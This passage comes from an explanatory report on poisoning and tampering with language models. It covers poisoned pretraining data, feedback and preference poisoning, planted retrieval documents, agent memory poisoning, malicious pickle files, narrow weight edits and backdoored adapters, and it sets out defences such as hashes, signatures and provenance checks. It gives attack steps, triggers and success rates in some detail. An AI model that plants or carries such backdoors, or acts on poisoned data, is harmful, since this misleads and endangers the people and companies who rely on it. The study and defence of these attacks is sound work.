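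Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here, adding clean data does protect the model. If *a* is 1, ten times as much clean data cuts the damage to about a tenth, and if *a* is 2, to about a hundredth. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less general harm as datasets grow.

A simple theory predicts that the exponent *a* should be 2. Training looks for the weights with the lowest error. A little poison shifts those weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the error is nearly flat around its minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove this under certain smoothness conditions. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so the conditions must not have held. Their explanation is that natural data carries much of its information in rare, extreme examples, and a learner that is more sensitive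 to those examples is also more sensitive to the poison.

Halder and colleagues worked out the exponent exactly for a simple regression problem, in which a number *q* describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful. With *q* = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so diluting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second. How well this describes a real language model is uncertain, and they present the link as a hypothesis.

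Poisoning a model with false information falls somewhere between causing general damage and planting a backdoor. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. In the 2025 study that used 250 poisoned documents, those documents made up about the same share of the 2-billion-weight model's training data, so at first sight the two results agree.

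But clean data contains accurate pages that compete with a false claim about a vaccine, and nothing that competes with a nonsense trigger. The effect of misinformation may well depend on its share of the text on that topic. Suppose that 0.01% of a dataset is about one disease. An attacker who replaces 0.001% of the dataset with false claims about that disease controls a tenth of the training text about it. If the dataset grows tenfold and the accurate text on the disease grows with it, the same false pages make up only about 1% of the topic. Neither study tested this directly, because Alber and colleagues give their result as a share of one dataset and Souly and colleagues only tested behaviours that need a trigger.

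If an attack's success depends on the share of pages about a topic that are poisoned, the easiest topics to poison are those few people write about. Thousands of accurate pages describe a common vaccine, but perhaps only a few dozen describe one insurer's water-damage policy, and 250 planted pages would outnumber them.

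## How poisoned data reaches a deployed system

A real attacker has to get access to the training data, which the researchers who planted a backdoor with 250 documents already had. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, practitioners who called poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no such access. They may well be right about their own files, but a deployed system also learns from and reads a lot of material that other people control.

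### Web addresses that change hands

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get chosen material into a large public dataset. Many image datasets are too big, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, to distribute as files. Instead, the publisher releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. The publisher checks what is at each address when compiling the list, but someone who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever is there by then.

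When an owner stops paying for a domain name, it lapses and anyone can buy it. All ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined included images on lapsed domains that were for sale. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% to 0.61%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M, which had taken nearly a year to compile, on the day it was released.

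Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterward. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests without supplying any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attack is harder because the new owner of a domain can change the image but not the caption. Carlini and colleagues tested it on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, which aimed to get a harmless image flagged as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used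 this method and found none.

A dataset's publisher can close this route by releasing a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets a download program reject any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download program. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Anyone who used the check would have lost 62% of the available images, which is a strong reason to leave it off. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

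This route matters more for image models than for language models. Most text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of the pages themselves. Buying a lapsed domain therefore lets an attacker change only what later crawls collect, and starting a new website would do much the same.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and anyone can edit it. It forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit would rarely end up in a snapshot. But if a false statement is on a page when the copying program reaches it, it stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the page.

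Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot program processed articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About 32% of corrections took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They used only past records and made no edits. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates as high as 25.3%.

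By the English estimate, an attacker would need about 3,850 malicious edits to get 250 into one snapshot. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would make this difficult. Changing what a model learns about one obscure subject would take far fewer edits.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors would catch 90% of vandalism if they had a day, compared with 50% if they had five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure. A delay would do little against subtle falsehoods that editors accept as true.

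### Comments and the developer's filters

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training dataset. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. They broke the problem into three steps and estimated the probability of each:

*P*(included) = *P*(page takes comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

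Researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced these comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived the software that extracts plain text. Of the pages whose poisoned comments survived, 5.5% then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, which remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, not in English or of low quality. Overall, a poisoned comment would get through both steps on about 0.13% of the pages, or one in 750.

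An attacker who picked pages at random would therefore have to try about 186,000 of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Automated programs already post comments on that scale. Advertisements also put a stranger's text on other people's pages, but they didn't work because the text that Common Crawl stores doesn't include them.

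The comparison with 250 documents probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A developer may also have an AI model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish that the 2025 attack relied on, but about two-thirds of the false claims about products survived.

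Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that contained poisoned comments favouring one brand over another. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Poisoned comments can evidently get into the training data, but they left little of this kind of bias in the finished assistant.

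Stricter filters of the same kind would not necessarily help, because they check how a document looks. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a service that opponents of AI use to feed plausible but wrong material to the programs that collect training data. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Some output from such tools is already in Common Crawl.

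Anyone with an internet connection can attempt these attacks on pretraining data. Graf and colleagues suggest that website owners make them harder by requiring a login or limiting how often people post. They also suggest that developers remove comments before training, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous text, or compare copies of a page from different dates and examine what strangers have added. The insurer that rents the finished model can't take any of these steps.

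### Labellers and bought datasets

Far fewer people can access fine-tuning data, but each has more influence because the datasets are much smaller. Even labellers who only compare answers can shape the assistant. Developers often use their comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answers people prefer, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

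In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), researchers added poisoned comparisons to a reward model's training data so that the assistant would mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. The attack was hard to detect from the reward model's ordinary test scores. It was easier to make the assistant praise something than criticise it, and the attack failed if the reward model had learned too little from the poisoned data. According to *PoisonBench* (2024), even a very small amount of poisoned preference data can change a model's behaviour substantially.

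A company that buys a dataset trusts the seller, the seller's staff and everyone who supplied the seller. It can inspect the data, but inspection works best against false entries. Fendley and colleagues point out that almost all published attacks add or change text, and that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion. If a contractor removed every approved water-damage claim from the insurer's records, the assistant might learn to reject such claims, even though every remaining record was genuine.

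The company can close much of this route itself. It can have several people label the same example, so that one dishonest labeller is outvoted, and keep a record of who supplied or edited each entry. The record also helps after an attack, because the company can use it to find everything that one contractor worked on. The US agencies' 2025 guidance recommends checking provenance as data is collected and running quality controls, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

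### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and developers periodically train their models on these votes. Users can't write the answers themselves, but *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a user can get around this safeguard.

In one attack, a user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The choice is random because the user could not reward a false statement the model never produced, and rewarding one it always produced would change very little. After the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement even when nobody has asked it to choose.

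Hillel and colleagues simulated this on models with 7 billion weights. In one test, they trained a model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned, about an invented animal called a "wag". They then had the model choose between a true and a false statement about wags. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. The rate was 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?".

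The attack using made-up financial news fits the earlier finding that clean data offers little protection. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without poison. In another test, the attack taught the model to leave out a security check when writing code, which it did in 60% of its answers to open-ended requests.

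The results for false facts were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, it went back to what it had known before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call their results with another common method of training on preferences comparable, but the figures were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers, which looks like a much smaller effect. Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot, where the developer may filter feedback before using it.

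Some filtering seems fairly easy. An attacker who needs hundreds of votes from one account is conspicuous, and a developer could limit how many votes it uses from each person. The developer could also discard votes on conversations where the user supplied the wording of the answer, as the attacker does here. An attacker with many accounts and less obvious prompts would be harder to catch.

### A company's own records

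The insurer's own support conversations become less safe to train on once an assistant, rather than staff, writes the replies. If the insurer fine-tunes on conversations that customers rated highly, a customer can steer what the assistant says and then rate the conversation highly to get it into the training data. The insurer can close this route by training only on replies that an employee has approved.

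Systems that retrain continuously are more exposed, because new data reaches the model before there is much time to check it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online, after interactions with hostile users had led it to post offensive messages, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). A spam filter that learns from every "not spam" click has the same weakness. The delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia would help here too. If the insurer held new conversations for two weeks before training on them, it could remove any from accounts it found to be fraudulent in that time. However, the assistant would also learn about genuine changes two weeks late, and that delay might be too long for a spam filter.

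### Documents that the system looks up

A document planted in the collection can change a model's answers without any training, because the model bases them on whatever texts the retrieval software finds. The model treats false documents the same way as true ones.

The software first converts the question *Q* and each text *T* into lists of numbers, using two functions *f_Q* and *f_T*. It then scores each text by how similar its list is to the question's:

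*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f_Q*(*Q*), *f_T*(*T*))

The software gives the model only the *k* texts with the highest scores, often five. A planted text must therefore score highly enough to be selected, and it must also lead the model to the attacker's answer.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built texts with two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's answer. They tested these texts on three collections, two from Wikipedia with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts and one from the web with 8.8 million. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. They assumed that the attacker could not see the collection, the search software or the model.

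With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three test sets. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. With each of the other seven models tested, it gave the attacker's answer at least 88% of the time.

Five planted texts can be enough in a collection of millions because the model reads only five texts, and the planted ones took up 96%, 100% and 89% of those places. They had to outscore only the few genuine texts closest to the question, so the attack becomes no harder if the collection grows tenfold with documents about other subjects.

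The attack seems to succeed less often when planted texts make up a smaller share of the retrieved texts. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of each planted text meant to get it retrieved, planted texts made up only 48% of the texts retrieved from the smallest collection, and the success rate there fell from 97% to 69%. Having many accurate documents on the subject would presumably make the attack harder too, though a planted text can try to discredit them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), one planted text claimed that a television series had six seasons and that outdated sources wrongly said four. The correct number was four, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered six.

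Zou and colleagues' test favored the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the exact wording of each question, and all the questions had short answers that are easy to get wrong in a specific way. The models they tested are also several generations old. But they tried two defenses, rewording the questions and screening out text with unusual perplexity, and neither gave enough protection. Perplexity screening doesn't catch planted text written in ordinary English, because the text is false but not unusually worded.

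To use this route, an attacker must be able to add to the collection. Employees and contractors can add to a private document store, as can outsiders whose letters and forms the company files there automatically. If the assistant searches the web, anybody with a website can add to the collection. The insurer can largely prevent attacks through the private store by letting the assistant use only documents that a named employee has approved. It could similarly limit web searches to a list of trusted sites, but outsiders could still edit Wikipedia if it were on the list.

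### Agents that remember

Many assistants now also keep notes about past sessions, so that they don't have to ask a customer the same questions again. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on this memory, describes the process in two steps. After session *t*, the software updates the memory *M* using the record of the session, τ, which includes every document the agent has read:

*M_t* = *U*(*M_{t−1}*, τ_*t*)

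Before each session, it uses the new request *x* to look up relevant notes, *c*:

*c_t* = ρ(*M_{t−1}*, *x_t*)

If the agent reads a planted document in session 3, the document becomes part of the record τ_3. Some of it may then enter the memory *M*_3, and the agent may look it up in session 4 or session 40. The attacker never touches the memory software, the agent's instructions or the user's requests. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies this kind of delayed attack, in which nothing visibly goes wrong in the session when the agent reads the document. For example, a claims agent might read a letter from a dishonest garage, save a note that the garage's invoices need no inspection, and act on it months later.

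An attacker may not need a document. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), the attacker only sent ordinary requests to the agent. The researchers reported that more than 95% of the malicious records got into the agent's memory, and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most of their datasets. Moderation software didn't stop it because each request looked like a legitimate task, such as changing which database record the agent should use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which summarises these results, cautions that the researchers mostly tested the attack in idealised settings. The attack harms other people only if the agent shares its memory between users.

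More realistic memory systems block some simpler attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through malicious web pages because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which software that removes duplicates would prevent. According to *MemPoison* (2026), systems that save only what seems important also discard many planted entries. The researchers then designed an attack that survives this selection and still worked when they reworded text or screened it by perplexity.

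Companies that build agents have a commercial reason to let them remember a lot. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the choices that make an agent better at long tasks, such as saving notes and looking them up more readily, also make its memory easier to poison. An insurer could keep a separate memory for each customer, so that a poisoned note affects only the customer whose session produced it. It could also record where each note came from and prevent notes based on outside documents from changing how the agent handles payments. Both measures would make the agent's memory somewhat less useful.

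### Where poisoning ends and prompt injection begins

Vassilev and colleagues classify planting documents in a retrieval collection as prompt injection. Zou and colleagues treat it as a separate attack because prompt injection gives the model an instruction, while their planted texts only state something false. When they planted explicit instructions in the same collections, the instructions worked on 62%, 93% and 71% of the questions, less often than the false statements did. Zou and colleagues argue that instructions are also easier to detect.

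A more useful test is whether the effect outlasts the session in which the text first arrives. By that test, if an email makes the insurer's assistant save a false note, the attack starts as prompt injection and becomes poisoning when the note enters the assistant's memory. A false policy document in the store is poisoning from the start, even though the model's weights never change.

The distinction affects which defences work. A filter for suspicious instructions may miss a document that contains none, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover poisoned memory. The distinction also affects survey results, because a manager who worries about planted documents might choose prompt injection, poisoning or neither. In the 2026 survey of financial institutions, the poisoning option referred to attacks on training pipelines,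 so someone worried about the document store had no obvious option to choose.

### Can outsiders reach the company's data?

Most respondents to the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues said that third parties had no access to their training data. Even if they are all right, many of their systems are still open to outsiders by other routes.

| Route | Who can plant something | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
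| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish or edit text on the web | The model's developer, dataset publishers and website owners |
| User feedback on a rented model | Any user of the model | The model's developer |
| Labelled or bought data | The supplier and its staff | The company that trains on it |
| The company's own records | Employees and, if it trains on their ratings or messages, customers | The company |
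| Retrieval collection | Anyone whose documents enter it, or anyone with a website if the system searches the web | The company |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads | The company and the agent's maker |

A company that only rents a model is exposed to poisoned data through pretraining and, if it connects the model to documents, through retrieval. Other people's feedback can also affect the model it rents. If the company fine-tunes the model, the fine-tuning data is another possible source of poisoning. Only a company that trains a model from scratch on data it collected itself can be fairly confident that outsiders cannot poison it.

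Some of these routes deserve more concern than others. An attacker who wants to harm one insurer gains little from poisoning pretraining data, which is slow and uncertain. Planting a document in the insurer's own document store works as soon as the software retrieves it. The insurer also has the most power to prevent this, so its manager can't leave the problem to the model's supplier.

The access controls that the insurer already uses against leakage will only partly protect it from poisoning, because they mostly limit who can read a document, while poisoning depends on who can write one. A customer can't open the insurer's claims files but can add to them by sending a letter. If the assistant searches those files, the letter may affect what it tells someone else.

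## How a model is tampered with after training

Someone who alters a finished model can test the result and keep changing it until it works. This gives them far more control than someone who plants a document or a web comment for a system to learn from, who usually cannot see what effect it had.

### What comes with a downloaded model

An insurer that downloads an open model gets a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all the space, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each. The other files are tiny by comparison, but editing any of them can change what the assistant does.

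The configuration file specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how the software should assemble them. Most wrong values would break the model. The dangerous entries point to custom code that runs as the model loads. Popular loading software runs this code only if the user turns on an option, but some models don't work without the code, so users have a reason to turn the option on.

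The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens that the model processes, and converts the model's output back into text. Suppose an attacker swapped the entries for "approved" and "declined" in the table used for output. When the model declined an insurance claim, the customer would read that it had been approved. This attack is crude because it would affect every claim, and somebody would soon notice.

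The *prompt template*, a subtler target, arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and the markers between them into the single stream of text that the model reads. It is usually a small program, so it can contain conditions. For example, an altered template could insert an instruction to recommend a particular garage only when the customer's message mentions a repair. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors of this kind. They leave the weights unchanged, so a check on the weights file alone would not detect them. But a template is short and readable, so an engineer who compares it with the developer's version can find the extra lines in a few minutes, whereas nobody can find tampering by reading 8 billion weights.

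The last component is the software that loads and runs all this. Some of it may come in the folder, and the insurer's engineers install the rest separately as packages.

### Files that run code when they load

Many older model files use *pickle*, the Python programming language's standard way of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these instructions can call functions, including ones that run system commands, with whatever inputs the file specifies. The loading software follows the instructions, so any code hidden in the file runs before the model is used.

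The code has the same access as the person who loaded the file, so if an engineer tries out a model on a computer connected to the customer database, the code can reach that database too.

Hidden code can also alter the model itself. *Exploiting ML Models with Pickle File Attacks* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in the file changes the model in the computer's memory while it loads. In one example, the altered model recommended drinking bleach to cure flu. Someone inspecting the weights stored in the file would see the original values, because the code changes them only when the file is loaded.

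Developers have had a good remedy for this since 2022, a file format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. It has no place for instructions that the software could run. Since 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has also by default loaded only a restricted set of data from pickle files. Old files and old software remain in use, though, and converting a pickle file to safetensors requires loading it at least once, preferably on an isolated machine.

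### Changing a single answer

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its weights, even if the model file contains only numbers. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security published *PoisonGPT*, a copy of an open model with 6 billion weights that it had edited to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. On a benchmark that tests how well models recognise toxic language, the edited copy scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The benchmark doesn't test knowledge of space travel, so it was unlikely to reveal the edit. Buyers who compare models by their published scores could miss an edit for the same reason.

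A little algebra shows how an edit can be so narrow. One layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *k* be the list of numbers that represents the subject of the question at that layer. The layer's output, *Wk*, leads the rest of the model to the answer "Neil Armstrong". The attacker works out another output, *v*, that would lead to "Yuri Gagarin", and replaces *W* with

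*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. For an input *x* at right angles to *k*, *k*ᵀ*x* is 0, so the added part is zero and the output is still *Wx*. The outputs for inputs close to *k* change a lot, so the model can still give the false answer when the question is reworded. Real inputs are seldom exactly at right angles to each other, so the method Mithril used adjusts the formula to disturb common inputs as little as possible. Such methods do not always work as well on newer models.

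Edits to a model's weights can also make it issue commands. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, planted a backdoor in an agent by reusing *neurons*, small units in the network that each respond to some pattern in the input. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, many neurons rarely activate in normal use. By changing such a neuron's weights, he could make it respond to a trigger and force the model to produce a particular token. A chain of these neurons could produce a whole command.

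He tried this on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by changing ten neurons and asking the agent to repair a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the computer to download and run a script from elsewhere. An engineer could easily run into this error during ordinary work, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger. TechRadar describes a single test and gives no success rate.

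Hu and colleagues had to poison the pretraining data to make an agent run a command. Papailiopoulos used no training data, but he needed write access to the weights, and anyone who can get into a company's model files may have easier ways to harm the company. His method is more useful to someone who publishes models for others to download.

### Adapters and re-tuned copies

Thousands of people fine-tune open models to write code or answer medical questions and publish the results, and companies save money by using these models. A malicious publisher can do the same but add a backdoor during fine-tuning.

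Many of them publish only an adapter, the small add-on file mentioned in OWASP's list. The usual type leaves each original matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The edit in the Gagarin example has the same form, with one column in *B* and one row in *A*. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to download, yet it can affect every answer the model gives. The publisher can also merge it into the original weights, so recipients don't see a separate file.

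AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test of this kind of tampering on five well-known open models with different designs. The author used one small round of fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in each model. The models behaved normally until someone asked them to edit files belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The author reports that the backdoor then worked every time in each model he validated.

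The trigger in this experiment was a subject, which the model had to recognise from many small cues. This kind of trigger is harder to train than a fixed word because the model may learn to respond to the wrong cue. It is also harder to find because a defender can't search the training data or incoming requests for one suspicious string.

In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg trained an adapter for a small open model and merged it into the weights. He chose "summarize today's meetings" as the trigger because people would use that phrase at work anyway. His example is a company that runs the model on its own computers because it takes data security seriously.

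Such experiments need little data or computing time. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model that behaved as though its system prompt contained a hidden instruction, such as one to add a malicious script to web pages. Creating a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Schneier on Security's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) called it "scary research". The BadSeek method also produced a model that classified any email from one web domain as safe, even if it was obviously fraudulent. An insurer that used a model like this to screen claims would have trouble telling the backdoor from an ordinary blind spot.

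### Ten examples for less than $100

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had tampered with an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* gives the fullest account. She first trained the model to use a different JavaScript coding convention, even when the user had told it not to. When that worked, she trained it to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's computer, which it did reliably after ten poisoned examples. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

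These figures come from The Register, a technology news site that the other outlets cite. Semgrep's own essay on the subject, published the same month, does not include them. The time and cost are plausible, because renting a suitable processor costs a few dollars an hour and BadSeek took half as long. The claim about ten examples is harder to judge, because Digital Trends does not name the model or say how often the flawed code appeared, how many attempts it took or what counted as reliable.

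It also mentions no trigger. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes Paxton-Fear as saying, "I did a proper backdoor", but if the model wrote flawed code for everyone, researchers would normally call the attack targeted poisoning. The difference matters to defenders because ordinary code review might catch a model that always writes the same flaw, while a model that does so only for one company's projects could pass every test its other users run.

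Ten examples is well below what earlier fine-tuning experiments required, where GPT-3.5-turbo needed at least 20 and the agent in *SilentCall* at least 750. The 250 documents in the study Anthropic took part in are not comparable because they were used in pretraining. Someone fine-tuning their own copy of a model can show it the same ten examples dozens of times, raise the learning rate and leave out clean data. Paxton-Fear's result is therefore quite believable, but it is little evidence of how many examples an outsider would have to slip into a company's own training data.

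The number of examples hardly matters to a malicious publisher, since writing 1,000 instead of ten might take an extra afternoon. The hard part is getting a company to use the resulting model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which reports training a few hundred backdoored models, argues that cheaply fine-tuned ones are unrealistic and unlikely ever to go into production. That seems right for a large developer that does its own testing, but a small company looking for a free model that writes better code might well be less careful.

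### Accounts, names and packages

An attacker can get people to use a tampered model by publishing it under a name that resembles one they trust. Mithril uploaded PoisonGPT under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original model. This works on people who mistype the name or don't read it closely.

A tampered model is more convincing when it carries the original model's exact name. Repositories such as Hugging Face identify a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks took over a name this way and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. Google's cloud service still listed the model under that name. When the researchers deployed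 it there, the code gave them access to the environment it ran in. Google has since started scanning for abandoned models.

The weakness resembles the lapsed web domains that Carlini and colleagues bought, but one takeover here delivers a whole model instead of a few images. An attacker could also steal an active publisher's password or access key. Existing users would then receive the tampered version as a routine update.

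Attackers can also tamper with a model through software packages. A company that runs a model may install dozens of them, each with its own list of further packages, and an attacker needs to control only one. Code in a package can read customers' questions, alter the answers or change the weights in memory after the company has checked the file. Attackers have already published malicious packages for connecting AI agents to company systems. Companies that rent a model need packages too, so they are exposed to this attack without downloading any weights.

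### What hashes and signatures can prove

Most of these attacks change a file that somebody else published, and cryptography is good at detecting such changes. Changing one weight out of 8 billion completely changes the file's hash, a short code that NSA and its partners recommend checking, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the insurer records the hash of the model it tested, it can configure its software to reject anything else. Engineers call this *pinning* a version. It blocks tampered updates sent from a hijacked account, but it also blocks genuine updates until someone checks and approves them.

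A hash is useful only if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. Someone who takes over a publisher's account can replace both the model and the hash posted next to it.

A *digital signature* deals with this problem. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. For a file *f* with hash *H*(*f*), the publisher computes a signature

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*f*))

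and the insurer runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*f*), *s*)

A signature check succeeds only if the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed. Without that key, an attacker who controls the account used to upload the model can upload a new one but can't produce a valid signature for it. The signature should cover every file in the folder, because a signature on the weights alone would still be valid if someone altered the prompt template.

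But a signature has the same limit as a hash. It shows that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, not that the training data was clean. Whoever made a malicious adapter can sign it too. The insurer would learn that the adapter came from that person, which helps only if it has some reason to trust them.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the problem to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a working program, and this one secretly inserted a backdoor into whatever it compiled, including new versions of itself, so reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Semgrep argues that a model's weights are even harder to inspect, because an expert can eventually work out what an ordinary program does but nobody can do that with a model. It wants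 independent auditors to examine how developers select, filter and train on data.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, agrees about the auditors but not about the threat from open models. A hostile copy has a different hash, so companies that pin the original release are safe from it. The blog also points out that there is an answer to Thompson's problem: compile the program independently with a second compiler and compare the results. For a model, the equivalent would be to train it again from the same data, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes the data.

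Repeating the training would be expensive, and two runs rarely produce identical weights, so the comparison would be much less exact than it is for a compiler. It would also miss poisoned data, because an independent team that trained on the same 250 documents would get the same backdoor. At best, the method could detect tampering that happened after the data was collected.

ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, recommends that companies list the data sources, model repositories, outside tools and service connections that each AI system depends on, and name someone responsible for each. It warns that often neither the AI developers nor the security team takes on this job. When somebody discovers that a package or an adapter is malicious, the company can use the list to find every affected system in minutes. The list doesn't show that a component is malicious,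 and it is only as accurate as what the suppliers disclose.

| What the attacker does | Number-only file format | Signature from the original developer | Record of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides code in the model file | Prevents it | Reveals it, if added after signing | Helps find affected systems |
| Edits the weights of a published model | No help | Reveals it | Helps find affected systems |
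| Alters the prompt template | No help | Reveals it, if the signature covers the template | Helps find affected systems |
| Publishes a backdoored adapter or copy | No help | Shows that it isn't the original | Shows who supplied it |
| Takes over a publisher's account | Limits the damage | Reveals it, unless the key is stolen too | Helps find affected systems |
| Compromises a package | No help | No help, unless the package is signed too | Helps find affected systems |
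| Poisons the developer's training data | No help | No help | May show where the data came from |

These defences cost little compared with retraining a model, and companies already use them for other software. If an insurer downloads only number-only files from established developers, pins the versions and reads the templates, it blocks most of the easy ways to tamper with its model. The remaining risk depends mostly on whether the developer is trustworthy.

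### Renting a model or running it in-house

An insurer that rents a model through a supplier's interface receives none of the model's files, so it can't accidentally load a malicious file or a backdoored copy published by a stranger. To tamper with the model, an attacker would have to get into the supplier's systems or work for the supplier.

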